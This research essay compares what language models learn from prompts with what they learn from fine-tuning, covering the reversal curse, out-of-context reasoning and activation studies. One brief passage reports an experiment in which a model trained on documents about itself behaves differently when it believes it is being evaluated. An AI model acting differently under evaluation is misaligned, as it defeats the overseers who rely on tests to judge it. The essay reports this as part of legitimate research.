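Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." Each description fitted only one person. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. Every fact was paraphrased 30 times. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, to teach the model that such facts are reversible. The researchers then tested the model on the first two groups in both directions, giving the name and asking for the description, and the reverse. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion weights.

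| Order in the data | Same order, after training | Reverse order, after training | Reverse order, sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The reversal curse is a model's failure to reverse facts it was trained on. Given a description, the fine-tuned models assigned the correct name about the same probability as a random name from the training data, with no reliable difference in any of 12 runs over four model sizes. A larger data set of 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did other training settings. The test with the sentence in the prompt was much easier, since the prompt contained only that sentence and three worked examples. Still, a version of GPT-3 with only 350 million weights got nearly every reversal right when the sentence was in the prompt.

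This result is hard to square with the strict view that fine-tuning is conditioning. Suppose there are 100 possible names, all equally likely, and training makes one description 90 times as likely after its own name as after any other. Given the description, Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the right name from 1% to 48% (odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99). The fine-tuned model in effect stayed at 1%. People often state a fact in both orders, and Berglund and colleagues argue that a good predictor would learn from this to expect the reversed sentence as well. Their argument counts against one possible defense of the strict view, which is that the model predicts text and not facts, so nothing forces its predictions for the two sentences to agree.

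Pretraining may have the same weakness. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name her son. This is weaker evidence because Berglund and colleagues did not know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

### Whole data sets in the prompt

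When a prompt contains only one sentence, a model has very little to search through. Lampinen and colleagues made the task harder by putting whole data sets in the prompt. Their model still scored almost perfectly on the invented celebrities with all 3,600 training examples in context.

The near-zero score after fine-tuning partly reflects a tendency to produce certain names, in addition to the missing link from description to name. The model had to give the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always gave higher probability to names that had appeared as answers in training, while the right names had appeared only at the start of sentences.

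Lampinen and colleagues also built data sets out of nonsense words, so that nothing from pretraining could help. One had a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each appearing in ten training examples. The model then had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning still beat fine-tuning, but by less than on the celebrity data. Nonsense words may make long prompts harder to use, since in-context accuracy on the celebrity data also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

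Another data set had 69 training examples, each containing the two premises of a syllogism. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp, choosing from six statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance but much worse than in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association can solve some syllogisms, because training on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" could make "all X include Z" more likely without any reasoning. The same association gives wrong answers when "some" replaces "all".

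The largest data set described a hierarchy of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, again with invented words. Its 2,200 documents resembled encyclopaedia articles and had 4 to 20 sentences each. Ordinary fine-tuning on this richer material did reverse some facts, probably because other facts in the data supported the reversed statements. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may more readily infer that an eagle is a type of bird if its training data also mention that eagles have wings. In-context learning did substantially better on reversals and syllogisms, even though the prompt held only an eighth of the documents.

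Neither in-context learning nor fine-tuning did well on categories for which the documents gave only the larger category they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that fact, as someone might infer that an unfamiliar bird has feathers. The in-context result may be partly an artefact of sampling, because each question depended on that one fact and a random eighth of the documents could easily leave it out. A rerun that kept the necessary documents in every prompt would show whether the inference itself is too hard.

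The advantage of prompts also depends on the model. On some of the tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that small GPT-2 models have a reversal curse even in context. Given "The son of Michael is John", they have trouble continuing "The father of John is". The small GPT-3 model had no such trouble with the celebrities, perhaps because its prompt also included worked examples. Models therefore learn to use prompts flexibly during pretraining, and attention alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

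### Training on conclusions as well as facts

Lampinen and colleagues closed much of the gap by having a language model draw the conclusions before training. They prompted it to write rephrasings and reversals of each sentence. They also gave it the whole training set as context and asked for everything that followed from a particular document combined with the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original training data plus these texts.

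Training on the extra texts brought fine-tuning close to in-context learning on the celebrities, and above it on many tests of the hierarchy. So the weights can hold the reversed facts, and a fine-tuned model can use them without seeing them in its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning lacked the step from the stated fact to its consequence, which the model had already taken through in-context learning when it wrote the extra texts.

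Splitting documents into single sentences helped most consistently with these extra texts, which repeat each fact in several wordings. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a kind of explaining away, in which an earlier sentence already makes a fact likely, so predicting it again produces a small gradient and little of the fact enters the weights. Wichers and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in a similar way.

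Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used a simpler method. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words of names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. But it works because the training data contain the reversed order, so the models don't have to infer it. The result is therefore not evidence that gradient descent on forward sentences alone can teach a model the reverse.

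### Reasoning over trained facts

A model could also draw the missing conclusions when it receives a question. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on new facts. They then gave it a few examples of useful reasoning and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Through this training, the model learned to recall relevant facts and combine them in writing before it answered.

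This model did about as well on syllogisms about a new version of the hierarchy as one with the entire training set in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues also fine-tuned it on a second hierarchy, with different names and mostly different properties, but gave it no practice in reasoning about that one. It reasoned about the second hierarchy roughly as well as about the first, so the practice had taught it something it could apply to other stored facts. Adding conclusions to the training data for the first hierarchy taught the model those conclusions but did not improve its performance on the second.

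Reversals were harder. Chaudhry and colleagues separated strict reversals from cases in which other facts offered an indirect path to the answer. Reasoning worked well in the indirect cases but remained far behind in-context learning on strict reversals.

They then returned to the invented celebrities, adding fine-tuning examples that asked for a random name from the data so that every name sometimes appeared as an answer. The fine-tuned model still failed when it answered without reasoning, even with 16 attempts per question. The reversal curse therefore can't be explained solely by models being unlikely to produce names that have never been answers.

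The reasoning model got some of the names right. In one successful case, the question asked which record-breaking free-diver had swum with the mythical Kraken. The model could not go directly from the description to the name, so it went through names one at a time, recalled the description that belonged to each, and rejected those that did not fit the question. In effect, it applied Bayes' rule by trial. This method fails if the model never proposes the right name or recalls the wrong description for it, and both problems kept accuracy well below that of in-context learning.

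### Why a trained association runs one way

Next-token training teaches a model to predict text in only one direction. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, treat a document as a list of supervised examples, where the input is the text so far and the label is the next token. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on biographies of 1,000 invented people. As the model got better at predicting an employer's name in the biographies, it also got better at giving that name in answer to questions worded quite differently. Both tasks had the same label, the employer's name. When a question gives the employer and asks for the person, the label is the person's name, and training to predict the employer does not make that name more likely.

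Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism. A gradient step on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the loss depends only on predicting B from A, and the gradient ignores questions that might come later.

As expected, other training objectives give different results. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed descriptions for GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, compared with 0% for Llama. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested which part of such training makes the difference. In one version, each training text gave a fact with some words blanked out, then the complete fact. When the blank covered the name, the model had to work out the name from the description.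 After this training, Gemma 3 with four billion weights reversed 45.0% of the celebrity facts and 16.7% of the nonsense comparisons, compared with near zero after ordinary training. When the blanks covered other words but never the name, accuracy on both fell to 0%.

They also examined the activations of models that had learned to answer in both directions. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, though they should have been similar if the models had formed a single representation of each fact. In Gemma, a linear classifier could not distinguish between the change in activations from a fact to its reverse and the change from a fact to an unrelated one. The models seem to have stored two separate associations, but a linear classifier could have missed a more complicated relation between them, and the distances are averages over only 20 facts.

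*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) shows that transformers can learn to reverse facts through gradient descent when a single trainable vector represents each person or thing. Wang and Sun trained small transformers on facts, some of which appeared in both orders, and tested them on reversing facts that had appeared in only one. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 would fit one that always ranked second. When each entity instead had a two-token name, with every token shared by ten entities, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

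Their explanation draws on the binding problem from cognitive science, which concerns how a brain or network joins scattered information into one concept. A transformer recognises a name in its lower layers when the name is in the question, and prepares a name in its upper layers when the name is the answer. Wang and Sun suggest that it fails to connect these two representations, so it can't use what it learned about a person when the name was the answer once the name appears in the question.

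They also identify a second problem, which is that training on one entity disturbs others with similar names. Let a and b be the internal representations of two entities, and let α and β be the activations that produce them in the layer below. Ignoring some details, a gradient step on the weights between the layers changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that helps the model with a, and the second is interference from b. If α is (1,1,0) and β is (0,1,1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so the gradient for b affects a half as much as the gradient for a does. If α and β don't overlap, the second term is zero.

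A network redesigned to predict representations instead of names could reverse facts, and it did better when Wang and Sun added a layer that kept entities separate. On arithmetic puzzles with up to about 6,500 facts each, the redesigned network learned the facts in training and beat OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. The design was specific to the task and required knowing in advance where the network would represent each entity, but the result is still a counterexample to the idea that facts in weights must be less usable than facts in a prompt.

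### Different inference or different access

When a fact is in the prompt, attention can compare the question with every earlier token. If the question repeats a description from the sentence stating the fact, the model can match the two and copy the name next to the description, whichever of them came first in the sentence. The model can't search a trained association this way. It has to start from whatever served as the input in training, so it can't retrieve the fact from a question that supplies only the output. On the access reading, this explains the gap, and the model may have learned the same fact from the prompt and from training.

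Chlon and Huang provide a way to make this precise. They measure what a model gains from data in bits and show that on average

gain = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations about answers, which even irrelevant data can provide. Decoding loss is the shortfall between the model's prediction and the best prediction its stored information allows. Suppose again that there are 100 equally likely names, so prior repair is zero. Identifying the right name takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. A model that answers correctly from a prompt gains nearly all of this, while a fine-tuned model that answers at chance gains nothing. But if the fine-tuned model can give the description for every name, its weights determine which name belongs to which description, so they must contain the 6.6 bits. Its decoding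 loss is then the full 6.6 bits.

The reasoning experiment is the best evidence that this happens in practice. Chaudhry and colleagues kept the names needed for the test out of the answers used to teach reasoning, so the model had to get them from what it had learned earlier. It succeeded on some of those names, which means the information was already in the weights. The experiments that added conclusions to the training data can't show whether it was, because those conclusions came from outside the fine-tuned model.

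Experiments with retrieval have the same limitation. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) describe the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem in *Latent learning*. Training a model on "Plato taught Aristotle" to answer "Who did Plato teach?" does not prepare it to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", even if it has learned to answer such questions about other people. They improved performance on many tasks of this kind by adding an oracle that always puts the relevant training text back in the prompt. This confirms that models use text in a prompt more flexibly than text they were trained on, but it doesn't show what was in the weights, since the oracle supplied the fact again.

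Some differences between learning from a prompt and learning in training are unrelated to the direction in which a fact is looked up. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on items with two features. A model learned one label for the combinations AX and AW and another for BW, and then had to label BX. The first feature is enough to determine the label in the examples, so a model that applies this rule will label BX like BW. Comparing whole examples doesn't settle the label, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Small transformers that had learned the examples in training always followed the rule. When the examples were in the prompt, they chose the two labels about equally often.

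The examples here were usable both in context and in training, yet they led to different conclusions, so this is better evidence for different inference than the reversal curse is. But after training on sequences that required rules, the small transformers followed the rule in context too. A language model with 70 billion weights also tended to follow rules in context, while one with a billion hardly did. Chan and colleagues did not test how language models of this size use examples in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference persists in them.

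For reversed facts, difficulty retrieving what the model has stored probably explains much of the gap. The strict view of fine-tuning as conditioning still fails, because a model that has updated on a fact should give better answers in both directions without going through a list of names. But the retrieval difficulty makes the reversal curse weak evidence about which hypotheses are more probable under the weights. An advocate of a shared inference can reasonably separate what a model has learned from what it can retrieve, provided that an independent test, such as reasoning aloud, can detect the stored fact.

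### From facts to personas

A persona should be easier to access after fine-tuning than a new fact. The celebrities were invented, so training had to store each link between name and description in the weights. A famous character is already in the model, with many traits that pretraining has connected in both directions, and fine-tuning only has to make the model more likely to speak as that character. The persona also needs no particular cue because every answer has a speaker, so a single shift in the odds can change the answers to thousands of questions.

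Where a persona does depend on one-way associations, prompting may be limited by them too. To adopt a character from biographical facts, a model has to identify the person from those facts, which requires associations in its weights even when the facts are in the prompt. If GPT-4 can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a prompt in which the speaker says she is his mother won't help it much to play Tom Cruise. This might be one reason Sturgeon and colleagues could not induce some obscure historical characters with 32 facts, although nobody has tested it.

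Descriptions of behaviour are more susceptible to the reversal curse than demonstrations are. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions for answering particular questions. When the instructions took the form "Answer this question with this answer", the models gave the prescribed answers more than 80% of the time. When the answer came before the question, the rate was below 7%. The model that learned to speak German as Pangolin was trained on descriptions of Pangolin's habits and then given the name. Asking a model trained only on such descriptions which assistant answers in German would reverse the direction, from habit to name, and might well fail. Training on answers in character avoids this problem because the model is trained directly to produce those answers.

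The access reading also can't explain why training on old bird names induces a persona but including them in a prompt hardly does. The prompted model had every example in its context and still responded as the ordinary assistant.

An experiment could separate access from inference by controlling how a model first learns about fictional characters. Researchers would invent 100 characters with a dozen traits each and fine-tune a model on documents about them. For half the characters, the documents would give each trait both before and after the name. For the other half, the name would always come first. They would then write a few of one character's traits as first-person answers and either put these in the prompt or train a copy of the model on them. Questions about the character's remaining traits would show whether the model had identified the speaker.

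If access is the only difficulty, then with either route the model should identify the characters learned in both orders and struggle with those learned name first. To compare how the model weighs evidence in each route, researchers could use sets of traits that fit two characters to different degrees. If both routes perform the same inference, the sets that most strongly favour one character in a prompt should also do so in training, even if training shifts the odds further. If the rankings disagreed for characters that the model could recall from either the name or the description, access could not explain the difference.

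## Patterns a model picks up from training but not from a prompt

On some tasks, fine-tuning works better than prompting. A model fine-tuned on thousands of distances from an unnamed city can often name the city, but the same model does no better than guessing when given up to 200 of those distances in its prompt. If fine-tuning and in-context learning perform the same inference, a prompted model should reach the right conclusion whenever its prompt contains enough evidence. The gap might mean that the two methods weight evidence differently, or only that the model can't do enough computation in a single pass over the prompt to work out the answer.

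### From a description to a behaviour

The first experiments in this line of work trained models on descriptions instead of observations. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which speaks German, and another that gives a country's international calling code. The test prompt contained a chatbot's name and a question. To reply in German as Pangolin, the model had to recall the description, treat it as a rule for its own output, and use the German it had learned in pretraining.

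GPT-3 models learned to act as a described chatbot would only when the training data stated each fact in many different ways. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attribute that difference to noise in the scoring. With 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Adding demonstrations by three other chatbots did not help unless the data also included paraphrases.

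Bayes' rule doesn't obviously predict this, because the paraphrases contain no more information about Pangolin than the copies do. Gradient descent can lower the loss on 300 identical sentences by memorising their wording, whereas the paraphrases share little except their meaning. A Bayesian could reply that 300 identical copies are evidence that the text is one that gets repeated, much as a run of similar answers in a prompt can suggest a pattern to continue.

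Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them. Combining two documents, one naming the company that makes Pangolin and the other describing what Pangolin does, was harder still. When the prompt named only the company, the best model scored 9%. These results show what training can do without showing a limit of prompting, since a model with the description in its prompt only has to follow an instruction.

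Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to inference about a hidden cause. Two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also included a description with no source, which agreed with one of the two. When these unsourced descriptions agreed with one source, TechNews, for 75% of the 40 chatbots, the fine-tuned GPT-3 gave TechNews's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. When they agreed with each source half the time, it did so for 60%. No training text said which source was more reliable, so the model must have picked this up from many separate texts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as inference about a hidden cause, with each source's reliability as the hypothesis.

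### Naming a hidden cause

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the descriptions and trained models only on scattered observations. They then asked the models directly about the hidden cause, a kind of question that was not in the training data. These are the five tasks, with results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Training data | Hidden cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities | Paris | Named the right city 56% of the time |
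| Coins | Single coin flips | A bias of 0.7 or 0.8 | Models trained on 0.8 gave that answer a higher probability, which identified the bias for 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | A rule such as x + 14 | Wrote correct definitions of most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Low accuracy, but better than guessing |
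| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | The hidden values | Gave the right value a probability of 80%, where guessing gives 50% |

In the location task, each model trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added an error of up to 200 kilometres to every distance. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions. When asked which of five foods was common in the unnamed city, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. The other four foods were from nearby countries.

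The researchers chose large, famous cities because the models had a strong bias towards them. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to name Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. In Bayesian terms, this bias is a strong prior. Prompts also induce famous historical characters more easily than obscure ones, so both training and prompting seem to favour well-known hypotheses. But Ankara and Istanbul are about 350 kilometres apart, and enough distances to nearby cities should overcome almost any prior. Training seems to have given this evidence less weight than Bayes' rule would.

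A model that fit the observations well could not always state their cause. GPT-4 answered questions about the hidden cause better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, even though it was no better at predicting the observations on three of those tasks.

The models in both papers are now several generations old, but later models have made similar inferences, including about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code could say that they write insecure code. In a newer counterpart to the Pangolin effect, cited by Marks and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama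 Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

Such conclusions may not be sound. *Generalization or Hallucination?* reports experiments on five language models and argues that they draw implications by associating concepts, whether or not the concepts are causally related. If so, the same process produces both correct and false generalisations, and some of what looks like inference to a hidden cause is a cruder association that happens to give the right answer when the concepts are causally related.

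### The same observations in a prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put the observations in GPT-3.5's prompt, with at most 200 examples chosen for their relevance to the question. The model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and no better than the baselines on locations, coins and parity.

The comparison was not designed to be fair to prompting. The researchers chose tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning could do and did not try to optimise the prompts. Fine-tuning also used far more examples, up to 32,000 relevant ones in the parity task. But the number of examples probably wasn't the main problem, since going from 10 to 200 in the prompt made little or no difference.

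An ideal reasoner could have solved either problem from the prompt alone. In the coin task, each head multiplies the odds of a 0.8 bias over a 0.7 bias by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. After 200 flips with 160 heads, the odds for 0.8 are about 170 to 1. In the location task, three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on the globe, so 200 slightly wrong ones should easily be enough to identify a major city.

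Parity problems require even less evidence but are harder to solve. If X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is even, then X3 must be 1, which makes X2 equal to 1 and X1 equal to 0. The three sums are enough to determine all three values, but the deduction takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before.

The failure in context also helps show when the fine-tuned models make their inference. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) notes that such reasoning could happen during training or in the forward pass that produces the answer. In the second case, a model would store many separate distances and combine them only when someone asks about the city. Treutlein and colleagues consider this unlikely, because GPT-3.5 could not combine the distances in a forward pass even when they were all in its prompt. The model must then have done most of the combining during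 training. I find this argument persuasive for locations and parity, but less so for simple functions, which GPT-3.5 could partly infer from a prompt.

Newer models are better at using patterns in a prompt but still have limits. With the distances in its prompt, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but did not match fine-tuning. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could learn a structure from their prompt, such as a set of states arranged in a line, and then use it for a different task. Many frontier reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, did much better than open models but did not fully solve the task. In *InductionBench* (2025), where models had to infer rules from data, worked examples in the prompt helped with simple rules, but the benefit soon levelled off as the rules became more complex.

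### Grammars learned by both routes

Ghosh and colleagues compare in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same strings from an artificial language, so both methods get the same number of examples. To make a string, a program repeatedly replaces symbols according to random rules, which the model is never given. One symbol becomes "3 1" or "1 2 3", another becomes "6 5" or "6 4 5", and a third becomes "9 8 7" or "8 7". Higher-level rules set the order of these sequences, so "1 2 3 6 5 8 7" is a valid fragment.

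Fine-tuning did better overall, but the gap was small in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Newer or larger models were not always better at learning from the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Llama-2-7B, and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model did worse than Mistral-7B.

Part of the reason may be the symbols. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that hardly occur in pretraining data. This affected prompting much more than fine-tuning, and prompting did worst with the rare tokens. Relabelling the symbols doesn't change the evidence about the grammar, so an ideal reasoner would do equally well with all of them. Fine-tuning can change how a network represents an unfamiliar token, while a prompted model has to use the representation it has from pretraining. Prompting's worse results with rare tokens look more like trouble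 processing the examples than a different judgement about which grammar is likely.

In-context learning and fine-tuning tied on languages with altered rules, but this is weaker evidence of a shared inference than it may seem. Of the five languages, both did well only on the one closest to the original. If an altered rule produces "1 3 2" where the original produced "1 2 3", a model that has learned the original grammar perfectly should treat the new sequence as a mistake, so knowing the original language better gives little advantage on the altered one. The tie also did not hold on a set of ordinary English sentence pairs, where fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar genres.

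Ghosh and colleagues interpret the falling correlation between the prompted and fine-tuned models' losses as a growing difference in inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalise beyond its examples. However, the early agreement may not reflect shared learning. After one or two examples, both models are still close to the original, so strings with high loss under the original will tend to have high loss under both. Subtracting the original model's loss on each string before computing the correlation would show whether prompting and fine-tuning change the model's predictions in the same way.

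### More computation or a different inference

Fine-tuning applies more computation to the same examples than prompting does, especially sequential computation. In the location task, one pass over 25,225 examples in batches of 32 takes about 790 gradient steps, and each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. A prompted model that answers immediately processes the examples through only its fixed stack of layers, typically a few dozen, before it produces the first word of its answer. The total computation per example differs much less, since a gradient step is commonly estimated to take about three times as much computation as a forward pass over the same text. But problems like parity need many sequential steps, and extra parallel computation doesn't replace them.

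Repeated passes over the training data widen the difference. In the grammar experiment, the best results typically came after 7.5 epochs for the Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3. Ghosh and colleagues also note that some earlier studies in which prompting did better used only one epoch of fine-tuning, or two to five. So which method does better can depend on how long the training lasts. Their own experiment matched the data but not the computation, which they say is hard to equalise because fine-tuning requires it during training and prompting requires it whenever the model answers.

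Limits on context length explain less. Because of them, Ghosh and colleagues compared the prompted models on no more than 32 strings, and Treutlein and colleagues stopped at 200 observations. A longer prompt might help with the grammars, where more strings improved the results. It would probably not have helped GPT-3.5 find the city, since the prompt already contained enough evidence.

Comparisons across model sizes partly support the computation account. If prompted models fail because they can't process the examples well enough, more capable models should narrow the gap, as GPT-4o did on locations. In three of the six families that Ghosh and colleagues studied, the largest model was the best at learning from the prompt. The other three families suggest that pretraining matters as well as size.

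A more direct test would let the prompted model reason in writing, which gives it as many sequential steps as it needs. In the previous section, such reasoning helped a fine-tuned model use facts it could not otherwise retrieve. Treutlein and colleagues did not let the prompted models reason this way, but suggest it for future work. A current reasoning model could presumably solve the small parity puzzle above, and could probably narrow down a city from 200 distances. If it did as well as the fine-tuned models, that would be good evidence that prompting and fine-tuning had differed in computation and not in how they weigh evidence.

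For locations, coins and parity, I think a lack of computation is the more likely explanation, because the prompted model did no better than guessing and showed no sign of systematically favouring a different answer. In-context learning and fine-tuning could still solve the same inference problem, with fine-tuning getting closer to the solution. Even so, prompting is a limited way to predict the effects of training, because a quick in-context test will miss any pattern that takes long to work out.

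A lack of computation is a less convincing explanation for the old bird names that change a model's persona in training but not in a prompt. Recognising old-fashioned language should take far less computation than locating a city from distances. Researchers could check by putting the bird names in a prompt and asking the model what kind of writer would use them. If it identifies a nineteenth-century writer but still answers other questions as the ordinary assistant, it has enough computation to make the inference, and training and prompting differ in whether that inference changes the model's persona.

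## What each route changes inside the network

A prompted model and a fine-tuned model may compute the same answer differently, which researchers can check by comparing their activations. In early layers, examples in a prompt and fine-tuning change the activations in nearly unrelated ways, but the changes become more similar in layers closer to the output. Other studies have found directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, and both prompts and training seem to move a model's activations along them. Whether prompting and fine-tuning perform the same inference depends on how much of the computation has to match.

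### A shared part and a part that varies

After each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Gröger and colleagues run a question through the original model and through an adapted one, which has either examples in its prompt or new weights. They subtract the first hidden state from the second at the last token of the input, just before the answer begins. After doing this for many questions, they split each difference in two:

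change for question x = average change over all questions + remainder for x

The average is the shared part of the change, and the remainder is the part that varies with the question. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the changes for two questions are (4, 3) and (4, −3). The shared part is (4, 0), and the remainders are (0, 3) and (0, −3). Gröger and colleagues measure size by squared length, which they call energy. Each change has an energy of 25, and the shared part accounts for 16, or 64%. Each change has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the shared part.

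A method that makes a model speak as the same character for every question should act mainly through the shared part, while one that picks out the most relevant example for each question should rely more on the remainder.

### Fine-tuning as a nearly constant push

Gröger and colleagues studied 18 open models with up to 27 billion weights on 26 benchmarks. Seventeen are ordinary tasks that test knowledge, reasoning or text classification. The other nine are behaviours. Four are traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate, and three are transformations, such as repeating the last word of the input. The last two are a cipher and a lookup table, whose arbitrary rules the model can't know from pretraining.

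LoRA moved the hidden states for different questions in nearly the same direction. On the ordinary tasks, the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the part shared across questions, which held 83% of the energy. Full fine-tuning gave almost the same figures, 0.90 and 81%. On the nine behaviours, LoRA's figures were lower, at 0.84 and 71%.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because a LoRA with random weights also had a cosine of 0.84 to its own shared part on the tasks and 0.66 on the behaviours. The hidden states for different questions probably have so much in common that almost any added matrix pushes them in similar directions.

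Better evidence comes from changing what LoRA adds. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the shared part, which is the same for every question, the models retained 85% of LoRA's gain on the tasks and 86% on the behaviours. They also trained a "shift adapter", which adds only one fixed vector per layer. Its average accuracy on the tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter required training about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

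The shared part is therefore nearly sufficient, but it isn't always necessary. Without it, LoRA kept 61% of its gain on the tasks, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. Traits depended on it more, and only 33% of their gain remained. The shared part alone reproduced 88% of LoRA's gain on traits but 64% on the lookup table, the lowest share of any benchmark. This fits the earlier contrast between familiar personas, which training only has to make more likely, and new facts, which it has to store.

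Gröger and colleagues could measure the size of the shared part for full fine-tuning but couldn't isolate its effect on behaviour, and size can be a poor guide to effect. When they trained the same matrices that LoRA trains, but without the limit on rank, the shared part held 95% of the energy that the update added. On its own, though, it kept only 69% of the gain on traits, compared with 87% for LoRA. So full fine-tuning may not depend on a constant push to the same degree as LoRA, even though the two look similar in these measurements.

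### What four examples in a prompt change

Gröger and colleagues studied in-context learning by putting four question-and-answer pairs before each question. For comparison, they trained a LoRA on 160 answers in the same prompt format. They then kept or removed the shared part of each change. The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the 18 models.

| Measure | Traits, prompt | Traits, LoRA | Transformations, prompt | Transformations, LoRA |
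|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the original model | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Gain kept with only the shared part | 64% | 87% | 46% | 89% |
| Gain kept without the shared part | −25% | 43% | −2% | 62% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than with no examples. On the cipher and the lookup table, the gain from the prompt was only 0.02, which is too small to divide into parts.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that prompts take a different and more input-dependent route. The evidence for this is good on transformations, where a constant push reproduced less than half of the examples' effect. It is weaker on traits, which are closer to personas, because the 95% interval for the prompt's 64% runs from 47% to 92% and so includes LoRA's 87%. The scoring also disadvantaged the prompts on two of the four traits, the pirate and a grumpy critic, because it measured overlap with the wording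 of reference answers, which the LoRA had learned to imitate. In four models, 87–99% of the prompted answers contained pirate language, about as many as after training, but they scored lower because their wording differed more from the reference answers.

The unequal amounts of data are another concern. Four examples may not be enough to establish a trait, and a partly established trait might depend more on the question. On four of the ordinary tasks, increasing the number of examples to 16 barely changed the share of the gain that the constant push retained, from 42% to 41%. This is somewhat reassuring, but 16 is only a tenth of 160, and the test did not include traits.

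Removing the shared part eliminated the prompt's entire gain, but subtracting a random vector of the same length also left only about 15% of it. Most of the damage may therefore come from the size of the disturbance.

The constant push also works differently in the two cases. LoRA adds a separate push at each layer, and the hidden state accumulates them. For a prompt, Gröger and colleagues had only the accumulated change at each layer, and they added that at every layer. If a prompt contributes u at the first layer and v at the second, the accumulated changes are u and u + v. Adding both gives 2u + v, which counts the early push twice. They tried several overall strengths, but scaling the total can't correct the proportions of u and v. This double counting could explain some of the prompt's apparent dependence on the question.

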